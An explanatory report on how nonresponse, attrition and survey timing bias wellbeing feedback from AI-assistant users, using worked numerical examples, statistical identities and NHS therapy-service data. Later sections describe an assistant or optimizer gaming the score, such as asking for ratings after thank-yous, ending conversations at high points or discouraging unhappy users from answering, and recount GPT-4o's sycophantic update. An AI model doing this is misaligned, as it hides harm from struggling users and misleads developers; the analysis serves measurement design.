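# Nonresponse, attrition and survey timing as sources of bias in wellbeing feedback from AI users

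## How wellbeing feedback is collected and where answers go missing

Wellbeing feedback is what users of an AI assistant report about how they feel or how well they are managing their lives. Developers can use it to evaluate a new version of a model in an A/B test, where some users get the new version, others keep the old one, and the developer compares the two groups' answers. They can also use it in training, by making the answers part of the reward in reinforcement learning, a procedure that adjusts a model towards outputs that earn more reward. Both uses rely on a wellbeing score, which is the average of users' answers to questions about how they feel or function.

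An average wellbeing score covers only the people who answered. Nonresponse occurs when a person sees a question and does not answer it. Attrition occurs when a person stops using the product or leaves the study, so later questions never reach them. Timing also matters, because the same person may answer differently after a useful conversation than on a bad night three days later. Missing answers can bias the average if they would have differed from the ones collected. For example, a person whose depression is getting worse may lack the energy for a questionnaire or may have stopped opening the app. If a developer picks model versions by their average score, a version can score highest because it changed who answered or when, even if nobody feels better.

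### Ways of asking, and what developers disclose

The simplest channel is the pair of thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath an assistant's reply. Nobody asks users for these ratings, and users rarely give them. A rating measures whether a person liked one reply, which is different from how that person is doing, but OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly connect these ratings with training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, for which the company added thumbs data as an extra reward signal. OpenAI also looked at thumbs data, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in small A/B tests before launch, and the results looked good. It began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout ended because the model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger.

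OpenAI says the changes together weakened the reward that had held flattery in check, and that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable replies. This explanation addresses what users like but not which users press the feedback buttons, and OpenAI gave no figures on that. If those users were unrepresentative, it would have been hard to notice, because the same kind of click was used in both training and testing.

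Users of Anthropic's assistant Claude can likewise rate responses with a thumbs up or thumbs down. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user presses either button, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train models on the feedback. Anthropic removes the link to the user's identity before using a rating and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. This protects privacy, but it also means that researchers studying missing answers cannot tell from the ratings whether an unhappy rater came back the following week.

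Unlike a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, a survey question inside the product appears when the developer decides. In this report, a prompt is one appearance of a survey question to one user, and a message is what the user types to the assistant. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, shows the prompt "How is Claude doing this session?", which is about Claude rather than the user. Anthropic's *Data usage* describes it as a product satisfaction metric and rules out training on the answers, so the company treats session ratings differently from thumbs ratings.

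OpenAI came closer to measuring wellbeing in a research survey in November 2024. Phang, Lampe and colleagues, in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, offered users a pop-up with 11 multiple-choice questions. Ten were statements such as "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend", with answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" that the researchers scored from −2 to 2 and averaged. Even these statements mostly concern the user's relation to the product, so someone who is doing very badly could disagree with all of them.

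A periodic questionnaire takes longer and measures more. The PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire for depression, has nine questions about how often in the past two weeks a person has had problems such as low mood, poor sleep or little interest in things. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so totals run from 0 to 27, with higher totals indicating worse symptoms. Because it covers two weeks, the PHQ-9 depends less on a person's current mood than a question about how they feel right now. It also includes a question about thoughts of death or self-harm, so a company that gives it to users needs a plan for responding to those who report such thoughts. Phang and colleagues used different scales in the other half of their project, a 28-day randomized trial run with the MIT Media Lab. These scales covered loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic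 use. Participants answered questionnaires before the trial, after each day's session, every week, and at the end.

A follow-up by email can reach people who no longer open the product, which feedback tools inside the product cannot do. Anthropic (2026) announced a monthly survey that partly uses this design. Each month, a small random sample of Claude users gets an invitation, as a banner or, for people who mainly use Claude on a phone, as an email. The email replaces the banner for those users and is not used to seek out people who have left. The random draw improves on buttons because Anthropic, rather than the user, chooses whom to ask. The questions, however, are about work: which tasks people hand to Claude, whether they produce more, and what they see happening to hiring.

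Anthropic says it will use the findings to improve its models and services, as it said of the interviews it ran with the same tool in December 2025. If someone takes part in several of these studies, Anthropic may analyze their answers together to see how their views change, but repeat participants will be rare in a sample that rotates every month.

Developers can also gauge wellbeing without asking users. From the content of conversations, OpenAI estimated that around 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency. Another indirect measure is whether people come back. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it tracks daily, weekly and monthly return, reasoning that people return to what is useful. Return is the reverse of attrition, and return rates do not show whether a user left because the assistant failed or because the problem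 was over. OpenAI notes in the same post that less time in the product is often a sign of success.

In the same post, OpenAI made its most direct public statement on the subject after the GPT-4o episode. It said it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but did not say what it had changed or what the new measures were. OpenAI has also convened an expert council whose members are to help "define and measure well-being". Anthropic is offering $5 million in grants for evaluations of how AI affects users' wellbeing. In its guidance, the company asks for realistic scenarios, often long conversations, with graders that the grantee has checked against human experts. These evaluations test what a model does with a scripted user, so they avoid nonresponse but collect no answers from real users.

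OpenAI's two posts of 2025 and Anthropic's pages on feedback, its monthly survey and its grants don't describe regularly asking users about their own wellbeing, or report response rates for any question. Both companies may do more internally than they publish. In *AI Wellbeing Dashboard*, the Substack author amandango proposed a public site that would collect people's reports of how language models affect their wellbeing and rank AI applications by those reports, to give developers a reason to optimize for wellbeing. Users would choose whether to respond, as they do with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but a high ranking would benefit developers commercially.

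### One user and three points of loss

Suppose Maria starts talking to an assistant in January, during a divorce, and the developer wants to know in March how she is doing. Her answer enters the wellbeing score only if she still uses the product, the developer asks her, and she replies.

Maria may have stopped using the assistant in February, perhaps because things improved, because it annoyed her, or because she got worse and withdrew from everything. The usage log looks the same in each case, since it shows only that her messages stopped. Even paid volunteers drop out. Phang and colleagues offered $100 for completing their trial, but 981 of the 2,539 people they recruited met the criteria for completion, and the results describe only those 981. Anthropic's monthly survey invites only people whose accounts are at least two weeks old. This rule is sensible for questions about work habits,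 but it excludes anyone who tries Claude for three bad days and deletes the account. OpenAI's estimate from conversations doesn't require anyone to answer a question, but it also misses people who have left, such as Maria, because its denominator is users active that week.

Even people who are still using a tool may never see a survey prompt. Phang and colleagues were studying spoken conversation with ChatGPT, which was at first available only on phones, but their pop-up survey appeared only on the ChatGPT website. They acknowledge that this limited who could see it. In Claude Code the survey is on by default, but users can switch it off or set the probability that it appears to any value between 0 and 1. It also doesn't appear for people who turn off usage reporting. The ratings therefore tend to miss a tool's most privacy-minded users, who drop out without refusing to answer a question.

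The timing of a survey question can also bias the feedback. A question at the end of a session reaches users just after they were helped or not, while one sent on a fixed date reaches them whatever they are doing. ChatGPT's break reminder, for example, which OpenAI introduced in August 2025, appears during long sessions and has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI does not present the reminder as a survey, but anyone who counted the clicks would have data only from long sessions and no way to record that a session had not been helpful. OpenAI also said it would keep adjusting when and how the reminders appear, which is reasonable but would be a serious problem if they were used to measure wellbeing.

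Finally, Maria may see the prompt and close it. Response propensity is the probability that a given user answers a given prompt. It is very low for thumbs ratings, and *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) reports that the share of interactions rated is often below a few percent. Phang and colleagues received 4,076 survey responses, 2,333 from randomly chosen users of the voice feature and 1,743 from very heavy users, and they warn of selection bias because answering was voluntary. Calculating a response rate would also require the number of people who saw the pop-up. To compare survey answers with conversation content, they needed people who had completed the survey and held more than 80% of their conversations in English, which left about 400.

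The three points multiply:

P(answer counts) = P(still using) × P(asked, if using) × P(answers, if asked)

With invented figures, the factors might be 0.6, 0.5 and 0.10 if Maria is doing well, which gives her a 3% chance of being in the average. If she is doing badly, they might be 0.4, 0.5 and 0.05, and the chance falls to 1%. Neither the drop in the first factor nor the drop in the third looks large by itself, and a developer who studied only the response rate among active users would see just one of them.

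### Three kinds of missing answer

Whether such losses distort the score depends on why the answers are missing. Statisticians classify the reasons using a scheme that Donald Rubin introduced in the 1970s.

Answers are missing completely at random (MCAR) when their absence is unrelated to anything about the user, as when a server fault deletes every tenth PHQ-9. The average score on the remaining questionnaires is less precise but still unbiased.

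Answers are missing at random (MAR) when their absence depends only on data the developer has recorded. The name misleads many readers because the gaps can follow a strong pattern. Suppose users under 25 skip the monthly PHQ-9 twice as often as older users, the developer knows everyone's age, and among people of the same age, those who skip it are no more depressed than those who answer. The raw average then gives older users too much weight, but the developer can correct this by giving younger users' answers more weight.

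Answers are missing not at random (MNAR) when their absence depends on the unseen answer, even after accounting for everything on record. For example, two users may have the same age, pattern of use and PHQ-9 total last month. One has since become much more depressed and, for that reason, doesn't open this month's questionnaire. Weighting by age or past score will not recover her answer, because the respondents who resemble her on record did not get worse.

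Nonresponse can bias feedback channels in different directions. Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, treat thumbs ratings as missing not at random (MNAR) because they assume dissatisfied users are more likely to rate. On that assumption, raw thumbs ratings make a system look worse than it is. A depression questionnaire that the most depressed people skip makes users look better off than they are. A developer who adjusts thumbs ratings for negative bias therefore has no reason to apply the same correction to a wellbeing survey.

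Whether missing answers are MAR or MNAR also depends on what data the developer keeps. If last week's mood fully explains who doesn't answer this week, the missing answers are MAR if the developer stored last week's mood data linked to each user, and MNAR if it didn't.

If younger users answer less often than older ones, a developer can rule out that answers are missing completely at random (MCAR). But recorded data can't show whether they are missing at random (MAR) or missing not at random (MNAR). For example, a developer might ask 1,000 users who are alike in every recorded respect whether they are doing well. Of these, 150 answer "well", 50 answer "badly" and 800 don't answer. Both rows of this table would produce those records.

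| | Users doing well | Share of them who answer | Users doing badly | Share of them who answer | Answers received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing at random | 750 | 20% | 250 | 20% | 150 well, 50 badly |
| Missing not at random | 500 | 30% | 500 | 10% | 150 well, 50 badly |

Let *q* be the share of users doing well, *a* the response propensity of those doing well and *b* that of those doing badly. The records give *qa* = 0.15 and (1 − *q*)*b* = 0.05. These two equations have three unknowns, and every value of *q* from 0.15 to 0.95 satisfies them for some *a* and *b*. Morandi and Viswanathan find the same problem in their model of thumbs data, where many combinations of true quality and response rates fit the counts equally well within each conversation topic. They conclude that the problem can't be solved without outside knowledge of how the feedback channel behaves.

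Recording more about each user does not remove the ambiguity, because it divides the 1,000 into smaller groups that each still have two equations and three unknowns. Adding more users does not help either. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. A sample drawn from all of them would give very precise estimates of the two products but would still not determine *q*.

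Information from outside the records can settle the matter, for instance from a second attempt to reach the people who didn't answer, or from a setting in which almost everyone did. Psychotherapy has such settings because of routine outcome monitoring, in which patients fill in a short standard questionnaire such as the PHQ-9 at regular points in treatment, often at every session, so that the therapist and service can see whether they are improving. Much of the evidence on who goes missing from wellbeing data comes from this monitoring, because clinics record who started treatment, when each patient stopped coming and what their last score was.

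## How missing answers shift an average and what an optimizer can gain

Missing answers distort a wellbeing score by an amount that depends on how closely users' chance of answering follows the answers they would give. Survey statisticians calculate this distortion from each user's true score *Y*, which is the answer the user would give, and response propensity *p*, which is the user's chance of answering. E[*Y*], the average of *Y* over all users, is the score a developer wants to know, and E[*p*] is the expected response rate.

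Each user's score enters the collected answers in proportion to *p*, so apart from chance the average answer is E[*pY*] / E[*p*]. Subtracting the true average leaves the bias:

bias = E[*pY*] / E[*p*] − E[*Y*] = Cov(*p*, *Y*) / E[*p*]

Cov(*p*, *Y*) is the covariance, E[*pY*] − E[*p*]E[*Y*]. It is positive when users with higher scores are more likely to answer, negative when they are less likely to, and zero when propensity and score are unrelated.

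### An example with 1,000 users

Suppose version A of an assistant has 1,000 users, and the developer asks all of them how they are doing on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Group | Users | True score | Response propensity | Expected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 700 | 7 | 10% | 70 |
| Low but stable | 200 | 5 | 5% | 10 |
| Deteriorating | 100 | 3 | 1% | 1 |

The true mean is 6.2. The 81 answers add up to 543 points, so the observed mean is 6.70. The formula gives the same result. The covariance is 0.543 − 0.081 × 6.2 = 0.0408, and dividing it by 0.081 gives a bias of 0.50. Only one of the 81 answers comes from the 100 people who are getting worse.

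These numbers are invented, and a tenfold gap in propensity between groups is large. With propensities of 10%, 8% and 6%, the observed mean would be 6.39, which is still 0.19 too high. The example also assumes that feeling worse makes a person less likely to answer. *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) calls this non-ignorable nonresponse, described earlier as answers missing not at random (MNAR).

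The response rate does not reliably indicate the size of the bias. If the well users became twice as likely to answer, the response rate would rise from 8.1% to 15.1%, but the observed mean would move further from the true mean, from 6.70 to 6.84. If everyone became half as likely to answer, the observed mean would stay at 6.70, because the covariance and the response rate would both halve.

Response rate and error are also only loosely connected in real surveys. Tourangeau, in *Science and survey management*, describes a reanalysis of 955 estimates of nonresponse bias, in which the correlation between a survey's response rate and the relative size of the error was only −0.19. The correlation was −0.40 when he and his co-author averaged the errors within each study and gave more weight to studies with more estimates. A high response rate therefore offers some reassurance about a survey as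 a whole, but not much about any one question. Tourangeau stresses that bias is a property of an estimate rather than of a survey, so the same 81 people could give an accurate figure for hours of use and a badly wrong one for mood.

### Why more users do not help

Nobody can observe a propensity directly. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, works instead with who actually answered. Let *R* be 1 for a user who answered and 0 for one who did not, and let *f* be the share who answered. The same algebra as before gives an error of Cov(*R*, *Y*) / *f*. Since *R* is only ever 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), and the error becomes a product of three factors:

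error = ρ × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between answering and the true score, and σ is the standard deviation of the true scores. The identity is exact for any set of answers, whatever made people answer, as long as the answers are accurate.

If each group in the example answers at its expected rate, ρ is 0.1127, the middle factor is 3.368 and σ is 1.327, and their product is 0.50. A correlation of 0.11 would look negligible in most research. The correlation is small here because even users who are doing well ignore nine prompts in ten, so who answers is mostly chance. Low response rates also limit how large the correlation can get. Meng calculates that if 1% of people answer a yes-or-no question on which the population is evenly split, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.10, even if they all give the same answer.

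Meng also converts the correlation into an effective sample size, which is the number of people in a simple random sample, all of whom answer, that would give an equally large error on average:

effective sample size ≈ *f* / (1 − *f*) × 1 / ρ²

For version A, this is 0.088 / 0.0127, or about 7. The developer can estimate the average across users about as accurately from these 81 answers as from 7 randomly chosen people who all reply.

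The number of users does not appear in that formula. With a million users in the same proportions, the developer would collect 81,000 answers, but their average would still be only about as accurate as that of a random sample of 7. The usual 95% confidence interval would narrow from 6.53–6.87 to 6.698–6.709. Both intervals miss the true mean of 6.2, but the second would look far more convincing. The error is 3.6 times the typical error of a random sample of the same size with 1,000 users, and 113 times with a million. This ratio grows in proportion to the square root of the population, which Meng calls the law of large populations.

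His example is the 2016 US presidential election, where he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it in a large survey. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would give an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of about 400.

A survey run through Facebook during the COVID-19 pandemic lost even more. It collected about 250,000 answers a week on whether US adults had received a first vaccine dose. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the survey with official vaccination records and found that in April 2021 a week's answers were no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people. By mid-May the survey overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. An Ipsos online panel recruited from a random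 sample of postal addresses was off by 4.2 points, with about 1,000 answers per round.

A reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021), objected that the correlation leaves out errors other than sampling bias and does not show whether a survey is fit for tracking trends. It added that the correlation can rise even if the survey reaches people in the same way, which Bradley and colleagues had acknowledged. Among the 1,000 users, for example, if 50 well users began to deteriorate and each group's response rate stayed the same, ρ would rise from 0.11 to 0.13. A developer could not conclude from that rise that the survey had got worse. The objection limits what the correlation can diagnose, but it does not make the 250,000 answers a more accurate estimate of uptake.

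Bradley and colleagues could calculate the correlation between whether people responded and what their answers would be because official records supplied the true figure. Meng notes that the collected answers alone aren't enough to calculate it, because they come only from people who responded. There are no official records of how an AI assistant's users feel, so a developer with a million answers has no direct way to tell whether they are as accurate as a random sample of 7 people or 700,000.

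### A worse version can win the test

Developers usually care less about the level of a score than about whether a new version raises it. Subtracting one version's score from the other's removes the bias only if the bias is the same for both.

Suppose version B harms some people. Of its 1,000 users, 650 are well, 200 are low but stable and 150 are deteriorating, with the same true scores as before. The true mean falls to 6.0. Version B also puts all the deteriorating users off answering the survey, perhaps because its cheerful tone makes a survey from the same company unbearable. The developer receives 65 answers of 7 and 10 answers of 5, which average 6.73, so version B scores higher than version A's 6.70 even though its users are worse off on average.

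The gap of 0.03 is small enough that chance would often hide it. With 1,000 users on each version, B would score higher roughly 60% of the time. But large products run larger tests, which make the wrong choice more likely. With about 60,000 users on each version, the expected gap would be statistically significant by the usual standard.

B wins only because it changed how people respond. If its deteriorating users had kept answering at 1%, it would have scored 6.66 and lost. Even then, the developer would have seen a drop of 0.04 when the true drop was 0.2. The 50 people B harmed would have switched from answering one prompt in ten to answering one in a hundred, so most of the harm would have gone unreported. Identical response habits in both groups therefore do not guarantee that the bias cancels.

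Random assignment doesn't solve this problem. It makes the two groups alike at the moment of assignment, but the developer compares only the users who answer, and the version they used can affect who answers. Three Google researchers, Yildiz, Safyan and Harper, simulated this situation in *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019). They gave each simulated user two hidden traits and randomly assigned users to a new version or the old one. The traits determined whether a user was satisfied, and the version had no effect on satisfaction.

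Each simulated test compared a new version with an old one, with about 5,000 users per version. In both groups, one trait made users less satisfied and less likely to answer. The other trait made them more satisfied, and in the new version's group it also made them more likely to answer. The response rate was about 15% for the new version and 9% for the old one, or roughly 750 answers against 450. The true difference in satisfaction was zero, but among those who answered, the share who were satisfied was about 7 percentage points higher for the new version. With that many answers, a gap of this size would be statistically significant more often than not.

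Yildiz and colleagues chose the strength of these links, so their simulation shows that the error can happen under full randomization, but not how often it does. One of several corrections they tried removed nearly all of the bias when they supplied both hidden traits, but left about 3 percentage points when they supplied only distorted versions of the traits. Real developers are unlikely to have even the distorted versions.

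Some companies let an algorithm choose between versions. One such algorithm, a multi-armed bandit, sends more users to whichever version has done best so far. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with always using the best version. *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome* (Mahrooghi, Moradi and colleagues, 2024) proves that when rewards are missing completely at random (MCAR), the gaps only slow the algorithm's learning, and its regret per user still shrinks towards zero.

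The result changes when the chance of a missing reward is related to the reward. Mahrooghi and colleagues prove that for any bandit that ignores the recorded information explaining the gaps, regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of users in at least one case. This is a worst-case result, so many actual cases will be milder, but the choice between A and B is one of the bad cases. A bandit that dropped missing answers would settle on B and lose 0.2 points per user for as long as it ran.

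Missing answers can also lead a bandit to favor an option while it is still exploring. In *Some performance considerations when using multi-armed bandit algorithms*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2022) simulated bandits that ignored missing rewards. The ones designed to explore kept sending users to the option with more missing rewards, because they had less data on it. By the same logic, an exploring bandit could send extra users to an assistant whose unhappy users don't answer.

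### Two ways for the score to rise

An optimizer is any process that changes a system to raise a score. It may be reinforcement learning, a bandit, or a team that ships whichever version tests best. To see what an optimizer can gain from missing answers, write the observed mean as *m* = E[*pY*] / E[*p*] and let both the scores and the propensities change slightly. The quotient rule gives

d*m* = (E[*p*·d*Y*] + E[*Y*·d*p*]) / E[*p*] − E[*pY*]·E[d*p*] / E[*p*]²

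Since E[*pY*] / E[*p*] is just *m*, this simplifies to

d*m* = E[*p*·d*Y*] / E[*p*] + E[(*Y* − *m*)·d*p*] / E[*p*]

The part with d*Y* is real change in how the people who answer feel. The part with d*p* is a composition effect, a change in the average that comes from who is counted. It is positive whenever someone below the observed mean becomes less likely to answer or someone above it becomes more likely to.

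For a step as large as the one from A to B, the formula is exact if *Y* and *m* in the composition effect take their values under B. Suppose the 50 additional deteriorating users would have been doing well under A. Their scores fall by 4 points and their response rate under A was 10%, so real change contributes −0.25. The composition effect contributes +0.28 because those 50 people and the original 100 have all stopped answering, which brings the sum to the observed gain of 0.03.

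The real-change part weights each person's improvement by *p*, so in version A a one-point improvement for a well user counts ten times as much as the same improvement for a deteriorating one. Even an optimizer that couldn't influence who answers would gain little by helping the people who are worst off.

An optimizer could do several things about version A's 100 deteriorating users:

| Change to the 100 deteriorating users | Change in true mean | Change in observed mean |
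|---|---|---|
| All improve from 3 to 4 and still answer at 1% | +0.10 | +0.01 |
| All stay at 3 and never answer | 0 | +0.05 |
| All become well and answer at 10% | +0.40 | +0.07 |

An optimizer still gains the most from a full recovery. But it gains more than 60% as much when the person doesn't answer the survey, which is almost four times what it gains from a one-point improvement. Discouraging someone from answering is also likely to be much easier than getting them through a depression.

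### What each rule for missing answers rewards

So far the developer has dropped missing answers and averaged the rest. Each alternative rule gives an optimizer a different way to raise the score without helping anyone.

A developer might count every missing answer as zero. On the 0–10 scale, the score then becomes E[*pY*], which is the response rate multiplied by the average answer. Silencing unhappy users no longer raises the score, because even an answer of 3 is higher than the zero that would replace it. Version A scores 0.543 and version B 0.505, so A correctly ranks higher.

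The ranking would reverse, though, if B's well users answered at 11% instead of 10%, because B would then score 0.551. The score now mostly measures how many people answer. Making every user of version A one point happier would add 0.081 to its score, and so would raising the response rate of its well users from 10% to about 11.7%. An assistant could quickly raise that response rate by pestering contented users for ratings.

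The effect also depends on what zero means on the scale. If a thumbs-up counts as +1 and a thumbs-down as −1, a missing rating counted as 0 is neutral, so the score is higher when an unhappy user says nothing than when they complain. The same is true of the −2 to 2 scale that Phang and colleagues used in their ChatGPT survey.

Meta has used a version of this rule in a working product. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, labeled each reply from the Meta AI chatbot 1 if the user gave it a heart and 0 if not. They then trained a model to predict the label and used the prediction as part of the reward. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of replies, so nearly all the zeros came from users who didn't respond. A reply that hurt someone and a reply that someone found useful but unremarkable would both be labeled 0.

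A third option is to fill the gap with the user's most recent answer, which trial statisticians call last observation carried forward. Suppose every user answered a month ago, when the 100 people now deteriorating under version A scored 6 and everyone else in that group scored what they score now. Version A then averages 6.497. Under version B, the 50 additional deteriorating users scored 7 a month ago and, like the others who are getting worse, have not answered since, so version B averages 6.500. This method misses nearly all of the deterioration in both groups and still ranks the worse version very slightly higher.

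If *L* is the last recorded score, the average under this rule is E[*L*] + E[*p*(*Y* − *L*)]. A new answer raises the average only if the user feels better than last time. The optimizer therefore gains by getting people to answer when they feel best and not after they get worse. This rule can also penalize a good assistant, because someone who recovers and stops using it keeps their old low score.

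| Rule for missing answers | Version A | Version B | What raises the score without helping anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing missing | 6.20 | 6.00 | – |
| Dropped | 6.70 | 6.73 | People below the observed mean stop answering, or people above it answer more |
| Counted as zero | 0.543 | 0.505 | More people answer, especially happy ones |
| Replaced by last score | 6.497 | 6.500 | People answer at a high point and not after a decline |

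Dropping missing answers is the easiest rule to implement, but also the easiest to exploit, because an optimizer can raise the average by discouraging unhappy users from answering. Counting missing answers as zero penalizes nonresponse, but it makes the score closer to a participation rate than a measure of wellbeing. A developer would have trouble explaining what a score of 0.543 out of 10 means for users' lives.

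### When the question appears

An average score can also be biased when every user answers every prompt. Suppose a user would rate their wellbeing 4.5 for 90% of their waking time and 7 for the 10% that follows a good conversation with the assistant. Their average is 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 7 = 4.75. If the survey appears only after good conversations, they answer 7 every time. These honest answers overstate their average by 2.25 points, several times the bias in the 1,000-user example.

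The bias formula covers this case if E is an average over one person's waking moments rather than over users, and *p* is the chance that the survey samples a given moment. If a share *s* of the prompts arrives after good conversations, the expected answer is 4.5 + 2.5*s*. When prompts arrive at random moments, *s* is 0.1 and the expected answer equals the true average. Moving a prompt from an ordinary hour to the period after a good conversation raises the score, although the person's day is the same.

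Badly timed questions can also favor an assistant that makes people worse off. Another version might lift the same user to 8 after a conversation but leave them at 4 the rest of the time, perhaps because they have stopped calling their friends. Their average would drop from 4.75 to 4.4, while their answer after a conversation would rise from 7 to 8. An optimizer given only the answers after conversations would choose that version.

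Timing can affect even the PHQ-9, because a person in a good mood may remember the past two weeks as better than they were. Meng's identity leaves out this recall error because it assumes that answers are accurate.

### What an optimizer needs to control

This can happen even if the assistant doesn't know that a survey exists and no one at the company wants a misleading score. Versions of a model differ in many small ways, some of which will happen to affect who answers, and an optimizer keeps whichever versions score well.

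The share of the gain that is real depends on how much candidate versions vary in their real effects compared with their composition effects. Suppose the two effects are independent and each follows a normal distribution around zero. If they have the same standard deviation, composition accounts for half of the winning version's gain on average. If the standard deviation of composition effects is twice as large, composition accounts for four-fifths. Testing more candidates increases the average gain but doesn't change these shares.

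But an optimizer can only exploit what it can influence. As with Maria, a user counts only if they still use the product, see the prompt and answer it. These chances multiply, so influence over any one of them is enough. Halving any one of the three chances for version A's deteriorating users would raise the observed mean from 6.70 to 6.73, the same as version B's.

Choosing who sees a survey prompt, or when, requires control over the survey software, which the developer normally has and the model does not. A product team that tries several survey triggers and keeps the one with the best scores is already an optimizer with full control over timing. A model gains some of the same influence if the software shows the survey in response to something the model affects, such as session length.

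Changing who answers a prompt takes much less, and an assistant can do it without access to the survey software. It writes directly to the user, so it can ask for a rating after a thank-you and not mention ratings after a complaint. Its general manner may also make disappointed users more or less willing to help the company with a survey.

If the survey appears when a conversation ends, an assistant that can influence the ending can raise its average score. It can wrap up while the user is pleased, or keep a bad conversation going until the user closes the window without reaching the question. Reinforcement learning can find these strategies quickly because the behavior and the reward are only a few messages apart. Han and colleagues found "bye" in 2.8% of replies from the most heavily optimized version of Meta's chatbot, up from 0.72%.

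The slowest route is retention, meaning whether people keep using the product. Everything an assistant does influences retention, but the effect on the score may take weeks to appear. Reinforcement learning that rewards single conversations can't learn directly from that delayed effect, but a team that compares monthly scores could favor assistants that raise the score this way without noticing.

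Attrition also changes the score before any user decides whether to answer. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) describes an in-product survey that was meant to cover everyone active in the past six months but could sample only people active in the past month. More active users were therefore more likely to be sampled, and only about 0.6% of those sampled responded. If frequent users of an assistant are also more contented, the same design would overrepresent contented users.

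Attrition can raise the average even when every remaining user responds. If all 100 deteriorating users left version A and everyone else answered, the mean would be 6.56, compared with 6.2 for the original 1,000. Differential attrition, meaning higher attrition in one group than in the other, can bias an A/B test in the same way. If one version drives away more of its unhappy users during a month-long test, and the developer surveys only the people still active at the end, the loss of those users raises that version's score.

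## Therapy services that measured nearly every patient

Finding out how people who skip a questionnaire are doing requires measuring them in another way. Two therapy services in England, in Doncaster, Yorkshire, and Newham, inner London, did this in 2006 and 2007. They were pilots for Improving Access to Psychological Therapies, a National Health Service (NHS) program to expand treatment for depression and anxiety. Clark, Layard and colleagues (2009) evaluated the services' first 13 months in *Improving access to psychological therapy*.

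### Two measurement systems on the same patients

Both services asked patients to complete two short questionnaires, the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7, at every session. The GAD-7 is a seven-question anxiety scale that runs from 0 to 21. In Doncaster, where most sessions took place by telephone, a case manager began each call by reading out the questions and recording the answers. Newham patients mostly filled in paper forms before seeing their therapist.

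The services also used a more conventional schedule for the CORE-OM, a general measure of psychological symptoms, and a form about employment. They gave patients both at the first assessment, at every sixth session and at the end of treatment. The table shows how many of the patients who had attended at least twice and had since left the service had final answers on each questionnaire.

| | Doncaster | Newham |
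|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,654 | 249 |
| PHQ-9 and GAD-7, every session | 99.6% | 88.3% |
| CORE-OM, conventional schedule | 6% | 56% |
| Employment form, conventional schedule | 27% | 54% |

The schedule probably explains much of the difference. Doncaster patients attended 4.9 sessions on average, so many left before the sixth, and those who stopped coming had no final appointment at which to receive the forms. Much of the missing data was therefore due to attrition rather than nonresponse. When patients fill in a questionnaire at every session, there is a recent score whenever they stop, and Clark and colleagues used the last available score as the final one.

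Suppose a Newham patient left after four sessions without completing a second CORE-OM. Her outcome is missing from the CORE-OM records, but the researchers can tell from her four PHQ-9 totals whether her depression improved. They therefore divided all the patients by whether their CORE-OM records were complete and compared the two groups on the PHQ-9 and GAD-7. They did the same with the employment form. With two services, two symptom scales and two forms, this made eight comparisons.

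In seven of the eight comparisons, patients with complete records improved significantly more than those without. The exception was depression in Doncaster when the researchers divided patients by the CORE-OM, which only 92 people there had completed at both the start and end of treatment. Clark and colleagues measured improvement as the fall in the average score divided by the standard deviation. This improvement was on average 1.72 times larger among patients with complete data, with a range from 1.09 to 2.47. Clark (2011) reports in *Implementing NICE guidelines for the psychological treatment of depression and anxiety disorders* that Newham patients without a final CORE-OM improved less than half as much as those who had one.

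A service that had only the conventional questionnaires would have overstated its results. If patients with complete data improve 1.72 times as much as the others and make up 56% of all patients, their average improvement is about 23% higher than the average for everyone. If they make up 6%, it is about 65% higher. These figures are rough because they apply the average ratio to both services.

The patients with missing forms still improved on average, but by less than the other patients. They had also attended fewer sessions, which Clark and colleagues suggest may explain the gap. Clark and colleagues did not report whether the gap remained among patients who had attended the same number of sessions. If it disappeared, the answers would be missing at random (MAR) given the session count, and a service could correct for the missing answers using its appointment records. If it remained, the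 service would need something like the PHQ-9 scores even to detect the problem.

### What the final scores leave out

The last session's score serves as the patient's score at the end of treatment. Patients answered at or before the start of each session, so the final score of someone who left after the second session was recorded before that session's treatment. The record misses any later decline, as it does when a developer carries a user's last answer forward, but here the last answer is usually only a week or two old when the patient leaves.

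The services stopped collecting data after the last session, so the evaluation included a single follow-up survey, an average of 42 weeks later. Staff mailed the questionnaires and telephoned people who did not return them. Newham contacted 165 former patients, and 60 (36%) answered. Of those who had been clinical cases at the start, 42% had recovered at follow-up, compared with 57% at the end of treatment. Recovery meant scoring below the clinical cutoff on both the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7.

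That gap of 15 percentage points represents nine people at most, and average symptom scores in Newham had not risen significantly. The missing answers matter more, because the true rate could be anywhere from about 15%, if none of the people who did not reply had recovered, to about 79%, if all of them had. Newham's respondents had finished treatment with much the same scores as everyone else, which suggests they were representative when they left but doesn't show how the other 105 people felt ten months later.

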